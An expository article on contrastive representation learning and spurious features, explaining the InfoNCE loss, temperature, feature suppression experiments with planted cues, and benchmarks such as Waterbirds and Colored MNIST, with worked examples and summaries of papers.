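# Contrastive representation learning and spurious features: when pulling augmented views together helps generalisation and when it does not

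## How contrastive training works and what makes a feature spurious

Contrastive representation learning trains a neural network, called the encoder, to turn inputs such as photographs or sentences into vectors, called embeddings, that other programs can use. The most common form does not require labelled data. A program makes two randomly altered copies, called views, of each input in a batch. The random alteration is called an augmentation. For a photograph, the program might cut out two different crops and shift the colours of each. Training then adjusts the encoder so that views of the same input get similar embeddings and views of different inputs get dissimilar ones.

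Many researchers have also used contrastive training to make models depend less on spurious features, which are cues that correlate with the right answer in the training data but not in general. Experimental results are mixed. Much of the variation is due to which views the training pairs together, which other inputs are in the batch, and what data the final classifier learns from.

### Spurious features and how to test for them

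The usual example is a classifier for cows and camels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a training set in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. A network can reach a low training error by separating green landscapes from beige ones, but it will then fail on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. The animal's shape is the core feature, which determines the right answer, and the background is the spurious feature, or cue.

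Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. By that standard, grass is not inherently spurious. For a program that sorts photographs by habitat, grass would be the core feature and the cow a distraction.

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, put figures on the example: 90% of cows on grass, 90% of camels on sand. Suppose there are 1,000 such photographs, half of each animal. A classifier that uses only the ground gets 900 right. Its 100 errors are all the cows on sand and all the camels on grass, so an average accuracy of 90% goes with an accuracy of zero on those photographs. This is why researchers divide the data into groups, one for each combination of class and cue, and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The corresponding worst-group loss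 for a model $f$ is

$$\max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

where $g$ runs over the groups, $P_g$ is the distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ within group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Ordinary supervised training minimises the average loss over all examples instead, and a small group hardly moves that average. The literature abbreviates it ERM, for empirical risk minimisation.

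Worst-group accuracy can only be measured if the cue has been identified beforehand, whereas an out-of-distribution test only needs data drawn differently from the training data. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) tested animal classifiers on images from camera traps, the unattended cameras that ecologists leave in the field. Classifiers trained on a few locations generalised poorly to new ones, where both the background and the lighting had changed. Such a test is closer to actual use, but a bad score does not show which feature caused the failure.

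To find out what an embedding contains, researchers usually freeze the encoder and fit a linear head, a linear classifier whose only input is the embeddings. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) evaluated its method, SimCLR, this way. SimCLR reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, matching a supervised ResNet-50, a standard network design. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) still describes linear evaluation as a standard protocol.

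The head's training data also affects how much a classifier relies on a cue. If an encoder represents both the animal and the ground, but the head is trained on photographs in which each animal nearly always appears on the same kind of ground, the head may put much of its weight on the ground. Low worst-group accuracy can therefore mean either that the encoder lacks the core feature or that the head's training data could be classified almost as well without it. Refitting the head on data where the cue does not predict the class helps to distinguish these two explanations.

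### The InfoNCE loss and its two terms

SimCLR is a convenient example of how contrastive methods work. It uses random crops, colour distortion and blur to make two views of each image in a batch of $N$, giving $2N$ views. Each view serves in turn as the anchor, the input that the other views are compared with. The other view of the same image is its positive, and the remaining $2(N-1)$ views are its negatives. At the largest batch size Chen and colleagues tried, 8,192 images, each anchor had 16,382 negatives.

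The standard loss is InfoNCE, a name that goes back to *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). For one anchor it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s_{+}/\tau}}{e^{s_{+}/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{M}e^{s_{k}/\tau}}.$$

Here $s_{+}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the anchor and its positive, $s_k$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the anchor and the $k$-th negative, $M$ is the number of negatives, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after each is scaled to length one, so it lies between −1 and 1. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the true positive among the $M+1$ candidates, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

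Since the logarithm of a fraction is a difference, the loss splits exactly into two parts, as Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, write out for a finite batch:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\,\frac{s_{+}}{\tau}}_{\text{pull}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log\Big(e^{s_{+}/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{M}e^{s_{k}/\tau}\Big)}_{\text{push}}.$$

The pull term falls as the two views of one input move together. The push term falls as the anchor moves away from everything else. (The positive appears in the push term as well, but with thousands of negatives it usually makes up a small part of the sum.)

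Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what minimises each of the two terms as the number of negatives grows without limit. The pull term is at its minimum exactly when both views of every input have the same embedding, which they call alignment. The push term is at its minimum when the encoder spreads its embeddings evenly over the sphere of unit vectors, if such an encoder exists. They call this uniformity. No encoder can achieve both perfectly on a finite dataset, because perfect alignment puts all views of an image on a single point and leaves gaps between the points. Wang and Isola also trained encoders directly on a measure of alignment plus a measure of uniformity, without a contrastive loss, and got comparable or better results on later tasks, which is decent evidence that the two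 terms account for most of what the loss does.

### What survives augmentation

The pull term discards whatever augmentation changes, since an embedding that recorded it would differ between the two views. The push term favours any feature that survives augmentation and distinguishes inputs. Neither term contains the class label, so nothing in the loss favours the cow over a spurious feature such as the grass.

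Chen and colleagues found a clear case of a spurious feature in SimCLR. When cropping was the only augmentation, two crops of one photograph had similar colour distributions, and a colour histogram was enough to tell one photograph from another. They conjecture that the encoder can use this as a shortcut. Distorting the colours removes the shortcut. As they raised the strength of the distortion from one eighth to full, accuracy with a linear head rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while the accuracy of supervised networks trained with the same distortions fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. They also report that with any single augmentation the encoder could identify positives almost perfectly and still produce poor embeddings, so success at the training task is weak evidence about which features the encoder used.

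A background is harder to remove by augmentation than a colour histogram. Two crops of a photo of a cow in a pasture will usually both contain grass, and the texture of grass survives a good deal of colour distortion. The cow's shape survives too, so the loss allows the encoder to represent both. Whether it does depends partly on how well the grass alone already identifies the matching crop. Feature suppression is the failure to encode one feature because another already solves the training task.

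*Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) shows how little the loss determines about the arrangement of embeddings. If two images in a finished set of embeddings swap positions, along with their views, the loss stays the same. Yet one arrangement may place the cows near each other and the other may not, and only the former is much use to a classifier. If trained encoders do tend to place cows near each other, the explanation must lie in the augmentations and the network itself.

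Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) treat this more formally in *The Loss Is Not Enough*. They model each input as the product of hidden factors, which for a photograph might be the animal, the ground and the light, and ask when an encoder that minimises the loss preserves the distances between settings of those factors. They start from an idealised setting in which a positive pair may differ in any of the factors, with small differences more likely than large ones, and every minimiser preserves the distances. When the pairs hold some factors fixed, as two crops of a pasture hold the grass fixed, an encoder that distorts the distances can reach a strictly lower loss than any encoder that preserves them. The encoder's architecture then strongly influences the representation it learns. The proofs assume unlimited negatives and an encoder that can represent any function, so they describe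 what the loss allows but not what a particular network will learn.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, treating a factor as a nuisance in the augmentations when a later task may need it. For example, colour distortion is a poor choice for telling ripe fruit from unripe, though it is harmless for telling cows from camels.

SimCLR computes the loss on the output of a small extra network, the projection head, and removes that network after training. The linear head uses the embedding from just before the projection head. The loss applies to this embedding only indirectly, and the embedding can keep some information that the projection head discards.

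### A worked example, and the role of temperature

Suppose the anchor is a crop of a photograph of a cow on grass, and the positive is another crop of the same photograph, with a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor. The three negatives are images of camels on sand, each with a similarity of 0.1 to the anchor, and the temperature is 0.5. Dividing the similarities by the temperature gives 1.8 for the positive and 0.2 for each negative. The exponentials of these values are 6.05 and 1.22, so the probability of the positive is 6.05 / (6.05 + 3 × 1.22) = 0.62, and the loss is 0.47.

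Now suppose a camel on grass replaces one of the camels on sand, and its similarity to the anchor is 0.8 because the encoder has recorded the background. Its exponential term is 4.95, the probability of the positive drops to 0.45, and the loss rises to 0.80. The pull term stays at −1.8, so all of the increase comes from the push term, which rises from 2.27 to 2.60.

Training responds by lowering the similarities of the negatives, though not all by the same amount. Wang and Liu derive the share of the total push that falls on negative $k$:

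$$r_k=\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

The camel on grass receives 67% of the push at temperature 0.5 and 99.8% at temperature 0.1, which leaves almost none for the other two negatives.

| Negatives | Temperature | Loss | Largest share of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 33% (each the same) |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 67% |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 99.8% |

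(The loss in the bottom row is lower only because a smaller temperature stretches the gap between 0.9 and 0.8. Losses at different temperatures are not comparable.)

A low temperature doesn't necessarily solve the problem, even though it concentrates training on the negative that shares the cue. The encoder could lower the 0.8 similarity by recording the animal's shape, or by recording the slope of the horizon or the direction of the light, if those survive cropping. And if the nearest negative were a second cow on grass, the same force would push the two cows apart.

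Wang and Liu describe this as a dilemma between spreading embeddings evenly and letting inputs that belong together stay close. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a temperature of 0.07 spread the embeddings more evenly, while 0.2 produced well-separated local clusters. In the limit of zero temperature, where only the nearest negative counts, the model learned nothing useful. In the limit of infinite temperature, where all negatives count equally, it did worse on later tasks than with the ordinary loss, by a fairly large margin.

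### Positives by label, and training without negatives

If labels are available, the positives need not be views of the same image. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, use every other view in the batch that has the anchor's class. Their supervised contrastive loss for anchor $i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_i=\frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}},$$

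where $z_i$ is the anchor's vector scaled to length one, $P(i)$ is the set of its positives, $|P(i)|$ is their number, and $A(i)$ contains every view in the batch except the anchor. It is the InfoNCE loss averaged over the positives, with the other positives included in the denominator. The place of the average matters a good deal. Khosla and colleagues reached 78.7% on ImageNet with the sum outside the logarithm, as above, and 67.4% with it inside.

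When labels determine the positive pairs, a cow on grass can be paired with a cow on sand, and pulling the two together discourages the model from encoding the background. How often this happens depends on the data. If 90% of cows are on grass and the rest on sand, two cows picked at random still share a background 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

Other methods still pull views together but use no individual negatives, so they need another way to prevent collapse, the useless solution in which every input gets the same embedding and all views agree perfectly. BYOL trains the encoder to predict, from one view, the output that a slowly updated copy of itself gives for the other view. SimSiam drops the slow copy and blocks the training signal from flowing through one of the two branches. SwAV assigns views to learned clusters, predicts one view's assignment from the other view, and requires each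 batch to spread evenly over the clusters. In all three methods, the pull has the same effect as in contrastive training on features that augmentation changes, but the arithmetic of similar negatives does not apply directly.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST

Three image benchmarks recur in this literature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still uses all three, along with a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

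Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

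With ordinary supervised training, Sagawa and colleagues measured an average test accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Both networks fitted even the worst training group almost perfectly, so the failure showed up only on new images. Results from ordinary training also vary widely with the training settings. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and to 6.7% when training stopped after one pass through the data, although average accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases. A claimed improvement over ordinary training on this benchmark therefore means little without knowing how the baseline was trained.

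Arjovsky and colleagues introduced Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset. As *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes it, handwritten digits from 0 to 4 form one class and those from 5 to 9 the other, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, and each digit is red or green. Colour agrees with the label about 80 to 90% of the time in the training data but 10% of the time in the test data. Because of the wrong labels, a classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy, while one that uses only colour does better than that in training but gets about 10% on the test. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that colour, by design, predicts the training labels better than the digit does, so any method that purely minimises training error will tend to use colour.

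## Easy cues planted in images

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen and colleagues planted cues in existing images, in amounts they could vary, and used a linear head to find out what the encoder still learned about everything else. They did this because nobody can control how much the background of an ordinary photograph reveals about which crops belong together.

These cues have no connection with the class, unlike the grass behind a cow, so a linear head gains nothing by relying on them. If its accuracy drops, the embedding no longer holds the core feature in a form the head can use.

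The design is a test for feature suppression by comparison: keep the encoder and the task the same, strengthen one feature, and see whether the head gets worse at reading another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, propose a formal definition instead. They fix a list of target features $h_1,\dots,h_q$ and measure how closely a linear function of the embedding $f(X)$ can reproduce each one:

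$$e_j(f)=\inf_{a}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h_j(X)-a^{\top}(f(X)-\mathbb{E}f(X))\big)^2\Big].$$

The embedding suppresses features, relative to that list, if any of these errors is above zero. This definition is broader than the usual one. The error can be positive without any competing feature, for instance because the network is too small. It can also be positive when the embedding contains the feature, but only in a form that no linear function can recover. To show that a competing feature causes the error, an experimenter has to vary that feature.

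### Digits on photographs, and a large digit beside a small one

Chen and colleagues first laid handwritten digits from the MNIST collection over ImageNet photographs. Each photograph got one digit image, repeated at nine fixed positions. They added the digits before cropping and colour distortion, so both views of a photograph contained the same digit.

The experiment varied the number of different digit images in the training set. If every photograph carries the same digit image, it is useless for matching views. With a thousand digit images, an anchor in a batch of 1,024 shares its digit image with only about one other photograph, so an encoder can nearly solve the training task by recognising the digit image alone.

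As the number of digit images grew, the linear head became better at classifying digits and much worse at classifying ImageNet objects. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head barely changed this trade-off. A supervised ResNet-50 trained on the same images kept nearly the same ImageNet accuracy throughout, so the digits were not simply hiding the objects.

A second dataset has printed figures for every condition. Chen and colleagues placed two MNIST digits at random on a canvas of 112 by 112 pixels. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. They trained a ResNet-18 either with SimCLR or with labels, using the same random crops, and then tested a linear head on canvases with a single digit. Accuracy on the 20-pixel digit, in per cent, was as follows:

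| Width of the other digit | Supervised | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 16.5 |
| 40 pixels | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.3 | 16.6 |
| 50 pixels | 99.2 | 96.5 | 87.5 | 16.6 |
| 60 pixels | 99.1 | 88.5 | 24.9 | 16.6 |
| 70 pixels | 99.1 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 16.9 |
| 80 pixels | 99.0 | 39.9 | 20.3 | 16.5 |

At temperature 0.2, SimCLR ends up barely better at classifying the small digit than a network with random weights. Most of the drop happens between 50 and 60 pixels, where accuracy falls from 87.5% to 24.9%. A lower temperature delays the drop but doesn't prevent it. Accuracy on the larger digit is at least 97.7% in every condition.

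Having several objects in an image does not cause the problem by itself. Chen and colleagues also trained SimCLR on canvases with up to 16 digits of equal size, placed at random so that they could overlap. The head still classified single digits with 98.9% accuracy after training with eight digits per canvas, and with 96.4% accuracy after training with 16.

Cropping probably plays some part. The 80-pixel digit fills a square covering about half the canvas and the 20-pixel digit about 3%, so a random crop will usually keep some of the large digit and will often miss the small one. But when the other digit is also 20 pixels wide, crops miss the small digit just as often, and SimCLR still learns it almost perfectly. The presence of a larger digit that more reliably survives cropping must therefore be part of the explanation.

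### Random bits

The third dataset gives the most exact control over the cue. Chen and colleagues drew a random integer for each image, regardless of its content, and wrote it in binary. They added each bit as an extra channel beside red, green and blue, with the same value at every pixel. Augmentation altered only the colour channels, so two views of an image always had identical bits.

On MNIST, accuracy with a linear head fell quickly once the images had a few of these bits. The same happened on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits brought a ResNet-18 down to the level of a network that ignores the colour channels completely. (Even that count is slightly too high, because the random draws sometimes repeat an integer.)

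Chen and colleagues then looked for a setting that would avoid the damage:

- **Batch size.** They trained with a range of batch sizes, and none prevented the fall. Nor did momentum contrast, a method that keeps a store of earlier embeddings to use as extra negatives.
- **Other losses.** They kept the pull term and replaced the push term with a penalty for deviating from a chosen distribution, such as a normal distribution or an even spread over a cube. On ordinary ImageNet images these losses did about as well as the standard one, with accuracies between 70.9% and 71.3% under matched settings. With added bits they failed in the same way.
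- **Temperature and weighting.** A lower temperature or a heavier push term helped slightly, but also lowered accuracy on images without any added bits.
- **No negatives.** In preliminary experiments BYOL suffered too. Chen and colleagues expected the same of SwAV but did not report a test.

The exception was a variational autoencoder of the same size, which the extra bits affected far less. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and learns to reconstruct the image from it. This plausibly explains the difference, because an encoder that keeps only the bits loses the information needed to reconstruct the image, so its training error stays high. An encoder trained to match views doesn't need to keep that information.

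### Why a few bits are enough

Some illustrative arithmetic, which is not a result from these experiments, shows how much of the contrastive task the bits can solve. Take an anchor with 1,023 negatives and $b$ random bits per image, and suppose the encoder records only the bits. The positive always has the anchor's code. So do about $1023/2^b$ of the negatives, since each code is one of $2^b$ equally likely ones. If the encoder places images with different codes so far apart that their terms in the loss are negligible, the anchor's loss is about

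$$\mathcal{L}\approx\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{1023}{2^{b}}\Big).$$

An encoder that gives every image the same embedding can only guess among 1,024 candidates, and its loss is $\ln 1024$.

| Shared bits | Negatives with the anchor's code | Approximate loss | Probability given to the positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (chance) | 1,023 | 6.93 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 64 | 4.17 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

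Each bit halves the number of matching negatives, and up to about ten bits it takes roughly $\ln 2$, or 0.69, off the loss. Ten bits deliver 90% of the possible reduction without the encoder recording anything about the picture. With 20 there is practically nothing left to gain. (The formula uses the average number of matches. Averaging the loss itself gives a little less, about 0.57 for ten bits.)

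The assumption that other codes contribute nothing is reasonable at a temperature of 0.05 but poor at 0.2. If every non-matching image has zero similarity to the anchor, the ten-bit loss at 0.2 is about 2.18. An encoder that gave every image its own direction, at right angles to all the others, would still have a loss of about 2.07. The losses differ by only 0.12, so the remaining incentive to use the picture's content is even weaker than the table suggests.

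A larger batch raises the bits-only loss, but the number of negatives has to double for every added bit. Chen and colleagues tested this directly by training with the push term alone on images containing only binary channels. The term stopped improving after a few bits, and each further bit required an exponentially larger batch. They estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images, more than most datasets contain.

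The arithmetic does not fully explain why the encoder ignores the picture. At four bits, a loss of 4.17 remains, which the encoder could reduce by also recording what the picture shows. The speed of learning must matter too. In a summary of the work, Chen and colleagues say that the model learns the added bits quickly and then stops improving. The calculation also does not apply to BYOL, because BYOL has no negatives to count.

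### How augmentation removes a cue

When cropping is the only augmentation, SimCLR can exploit the colour histogram as a shortcut. This shortcut is similar to the random bits but occurs naturally in images, and colour distortion removes it.

An augmentation has to fit the cue, and its general strength is a poor guide to whether it does. Chen and colleagues, who introduced SimCLR, tried AutoAugment, an elaborate set of image alterations tuned for supervised training. Supervised networks got their best result in the comparison with it, 77.1%, but SimCLR reached only 61.1%, about two points less than with cropping and full colour distortion.

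*Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), which introduced BYOL, measured the effect of restoring the colour shortcut. Without colour distortion, SimCLR lost 22.2 percentage points on ImageNet and BYOL lost 9.1. With random crops as the only augmentation, SimCLR fell from 67.9% to 40.3% and BYOL from 72.5% to 59.4%. The paper's explanation is that BYOL's encoder is trained to predict whatever its slowly updated copy has captured, which encourages it to retain features beyond the colour histogram even when the histogram alone is enough to match the views. Dropping the negatives evidently reduces the problem, but preliminary results in which BYOL failed on random bits suggest that it doesn't eliminate it.

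Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, prove how an augmentation can remove an unwanted feature in a simplified setting. They model each input as

$$x = \mathbf{M}z+\xi .$$

The vector $z$ lists $d$ possible features. Each entry is −1, 0 or 1, and nearly all are 0 in any one input, just as a photograph contains only a few of all possible objects. Each column of $\mathbf{M}$ is the pattern that one feature contributes, spread thinly over many coordinates. The last term, $\xi$, is dense noise, which adds an independent random value with variance $\sigma^2$ to every coordinate. In total, the noise is far larger than the features. Features recur across many inputs, but the noise is nearly uncorrelated between inputs, so it identifies each input very well.

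Consider a neuron that weights the coordinates by the pattern of feature $j$, which is the best way to detect that feature. Suppose first that there is no augmentation, so that the two views are the same. Before any threshold, the average product of the neuron's two responses is

$$\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]+\sigma^2 .$$

In Wen and Li's model, $\sigma^2$ is the larger of these two quantities when $d$ is large, so most of the agreement between views comes from the noise, even for a neuron fully aligned with a feature.

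Wen and Li's augmentation, RandomMask, is a simplified version of cropping. It randomly assigns each coordinate to one of the two views with equal probability, sets it to zero in the other, and doubles the values it keeps. The two views share no coordinates and their noise is independent, so the $\sigma^2$ term averages to zero. The feature's pattern extends over many coordinates, so each view contains about half of it, and the $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]$ term stays almost unchanged. Wen and Li call this effect "feature decoupling".

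They then follow the training of a network with one hidden layer. Without augmentation, the loss approaches zero, yet the embedding of an input points in almost the same direction as the embedding of its noise alone. A linear head on that embedding fails to predict a weighted sum of the features, however many labelled examples it is trained on. With RandomMask, the embedding of an input is close to the embedding of the same input without noise, and a linear head can predict the sum after training on slightly more than $d$ labelled examples.

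Wen and Li also looked at the filters of larger networks trained on CIFAR-10. The filters showed no meaningful pattern without augmentation, mixtures of colour with crops alone, and clearer edges and shapes with colour distortion. These pictures fit the theory, but they are weaker evidence than the proof. The proof depends on a linear data model and on biases that Wen and Li adjust by hand during training. Wen and Li suggest that real images need a hierarchical model and deeper networks.

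The proof also helps explain why cropping cannot remove random bits. RandomMask works because the noise in one half of the coordinates is independent of the noise in the other half. A random-bit channel has the same value at every pixel, so any half of the channel is enough to recover the bit. Grass behind a cow is more like the bit than the noise, because one patch of pasture looks much like another. Removing such a cue requires views that alter the cue itself. Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, note that handcrafted augmentations do not work across all datasets and tasks.

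### Tests on more realistic images

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their datasets are not fully realistic, because competing features are very hard to control in large collections of real images. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) likewise notes that the studies that established feature suppression manipulated their inputs. The more recent tests on real images have less control over competing features, and their results have to be read with that in mind.

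Farndale, Henderson and colleagues (2025) cover both kinds of data in *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging*. Their artificial test joins an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, with 0 always beside a car and 1 always beside a truck, so the digit predicts the class. Standard self-supervised training gave nearly 100% accuracy. When the digits were randomised, accuracy fell to 64%, compared with 50% for guessing and 72.6% for a model trained on the photographs alone. The encoder had learned something about the vehicles, but less than it could have, which is a milder failure than the one with random bits.

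For real data, Farndale and colleagues used microscope images of tissue in which each channel shows the location of one protein. SimCLR's embeddings distinguished broad cell types with 89.7% accuracy, but T-cell subtypes, which depend on a few faint channels, with only 55.4%. They then trained encoders with their own method, SpliCER, which reserves part of the embedding for each channel and aligns that part with an embedding of the channel alone. T-cell accuracy rose to 84.7%, while cell-type accuracy stayed almost the same, at 89.5%. So the images contained the information needed to distinguish the subtypes, and the encoder could represent it alongside the simpler features.

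They also ran two controls. Aligning the whole embedding with every channel, without reserving portions, raised T-cell accuracy only to 68.9%. On satellite images, splitting by channel helped when all 13 spectral bands were available but made no difference when the encoder received only red, green and blue. Together these results are the best evidence here that something like feature suppression occurs in real images. The evidence is still weaker than Chen and colleagues' design would give, because nobody removed the easy channels to see whether SimCLR would then learn the faint ones. Farndale and colleagues also suggest another possible cause, that a faint feature can be hard to tell from the variation that augmentation adds.

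The evidence from Wu and colleagues is thinner. Their proposed loss treats the two views of each image as a small class and rewards embeddings that vary much more between these classes than within them. They first tested it in a simulation similar to Wen and Li's model, where two of 18 coordinates determined the class and the other 16 were random noise. In the single run reported, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 58.0% accuracy on SimCLR's embeddings and 85.3% on those from the new loss, where chance is 50%. They then pretrained encoders on white blood cell images and fine-tuned them to diagnose a rare leukaemia. SimCLR's encoder diagnosed 16 of the 24 test patients correctly (66.7%), and the new loss's encoder diagnosed 18 (75.0%). That is a difference of only two patients, and they did not identify any feature in the medical images that SimCLR had suppressed.

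The large and small digits have a loose parallel in photographs. In an example in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), moving a dog from the centre of a picture to the edge removed "dog" from the concepts with high weight in the embedding produced by CLIP, a model that learns by matching images to their captions. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) shows CLIP failing to locate a person when a plane, a motorcycle or a bus dominates the photograph. However, CLIP may neglect the other objects because its training captions tend to name the main object and omit the rest.

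Medical images also contain a strong cue that nobody planted, the hospital they came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) evaluated publicly available models that turn tissue images into embeddings, and found that the embeddings clustered more visibly by medical centre than by tissue or cancer type. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises that evaluation and reports that, for nine of the ten models, a classifier could predict the centre from the embeddings with 93–99% accuracy. These results show that large models strongly encode an irrelevant cue, but not that the cue suppresses information about the cancer, since an embedding can record both. The comparison also did not isolate the effect of a contrastive loss.

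## Making the comparison harder: temperature, hard negatives and altered embeddings

Removing a cue by augmentation requires knowing what the cue is and how to alter it. Changing the loss or the choice of negatives might make that knowledge unnecessary. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) made the training task harder, so that easy features were no longer enough to pick out the positive. They then measured which features the encoder learned. The encoder mostly exchanged one feature for another, so they proposed a modified loss to avoid that exchange.

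### Why minimising the loss is not enough

Robinson and colleagues prove a result about the loss itself. They model each input as a set of independent features $z^1,\dots,z^n$, each distributed uniformly over the same sphere as the embeddings. They assume that no two inputs ever produce the same view and that the number of negatives grows without limit. An encoder suppresses a feature if its embeddings have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes, and distinguishes the feature if different values lead to embeddings in separate regions. This definition of suppression is stricter than the one Wu and colleagues use, which requires only that no linear function recovers the feature perfectly.

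Proposition 1 states that for any feature, some encoder that suppresses it and some encoder that distinguishes it both reach the lowest possible loss. The proof constructs them. Take an encoder that outputs the $k$-th feature and nothing else:

$$f_k(x)=z^k .$$

Both views of an input have the same $z^k$, so their embeddings coincide and the pull term is at its minimum. Since $z^k$ is spread evenly over the sphere, the embeddings are too, and the push term is also at its minimum. This holds for every $k$, so an encoder that outputs only the first feature is optimal, even though its embeddings contain no information about the second. An encoder that outputs only the second feature achieves the same loss.

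The proposition shows that better optimisation cannot be a general cure for feature suppression. However, its proof assumes that each feature is rich enough to identify an input by itself. A colour feature with ten possible values is too coarse for this, because many images in a large batch have the same colour. The proposition therefore does not show that a colour-only encoder would be optimal on real data.

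Robinson and colleagues then checked whether a lower loss can go with worse embeddings in practice, using two datasets with known features:

- **Trifeature** has 100,000 images, each with one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Every combination occurs 100 times.
- **STL-digits** places nine copies of an MNIST digit, in a three-by-three grid, on a photograph from STL10, a collection with ten object classes.

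They trained ResNet-18 encoders with SimCLR, 33 on Trifeature and seven on STL-digits, varying the temperature and the choice of negatives. On Trifeature they left out colour distortion, which would have corrupted one of the features under study. For each feature, they computed the correlation between the encoders' loss and the error of a linear head. Encoders with a lower loss tended to have a lower error on colour and digits, but a higher error on shape, texture and the STL10 objects.

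This correlation is good evidence against choosing an encoder by its loss, but weaker evidence that reducing the loss causes the harm. Robinson and colleagues evaluated every encoder's loss at temperature 0.5, regardless of its training temperature, which favours encoders trained at 0.5. The correlation may therefore largely reflect the training settings.

### Which solution training reaches

If very different encoders can minimise the loss, something other than the loss must determine which one training finds. Li and colleagues attribute suppression to local minima, solutions that no small change improves although better ones exist. They prove that the contrastive loss has many local minima that discard significant information, even when the embedding has many dimensions. On their account, suppression occurs because training fails to minimise the loss, whereas Proposition 1 allows it even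 when training reaches the lowest possible loss.

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, looked at which of the minimisers training prefers. In their model an input combines a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), one of $K-2$ irrelevant features, such as a type of background, and noise. The encoder is linear, with $p$ outputs, and the loss uses squared similarities in place of exponentials. Write $\phi_j$ for the strength of feature $j$, with the class as feature 1 and the subclass as feature 2. The result depends on this list:

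$$1,\quad \phi_1^2,\quad \phi_2^2,\quad \frac{\phi_3^2}{K-2},\ \dots,\ \frac{\phi_K^2}{K-2}.$$

The leading 1 accounts for the encoder's constant offset. Each other entry is the variance of one feature, which measures how well that feature distinguishes inputs. The variance of an irrelevant feature is divided by $K-2$ because only a fraction $1/(K-2)$ of the inputs contains it.

Xue and colleagues prove that if the class entry is not among the $p$ largest, then with high probability some minimiser of the loss still encodes the class, but the minimiser with the smallest weights does not encode it at all. For example, a class feature of strength 0.8, a subclass feature of strength 1 and two irrelevant features of strength 1.2 give the entries 1, 0.64, 1, 0.72 and 0.72. The class entry, 0.64, is the smallest, so the minimiser with the smallest weights omits the class if there are four outputs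 but encodes it if there are five.

A second theorem shows that enlarging the embedding does not help when every training input has its own irrelevant feature and augmentation disturbs the class a little but leaves that feature intact. The minimiser with the smallest weights then discards the class at any embedding size. Augmentation that alters the irrelevant feature solves this.

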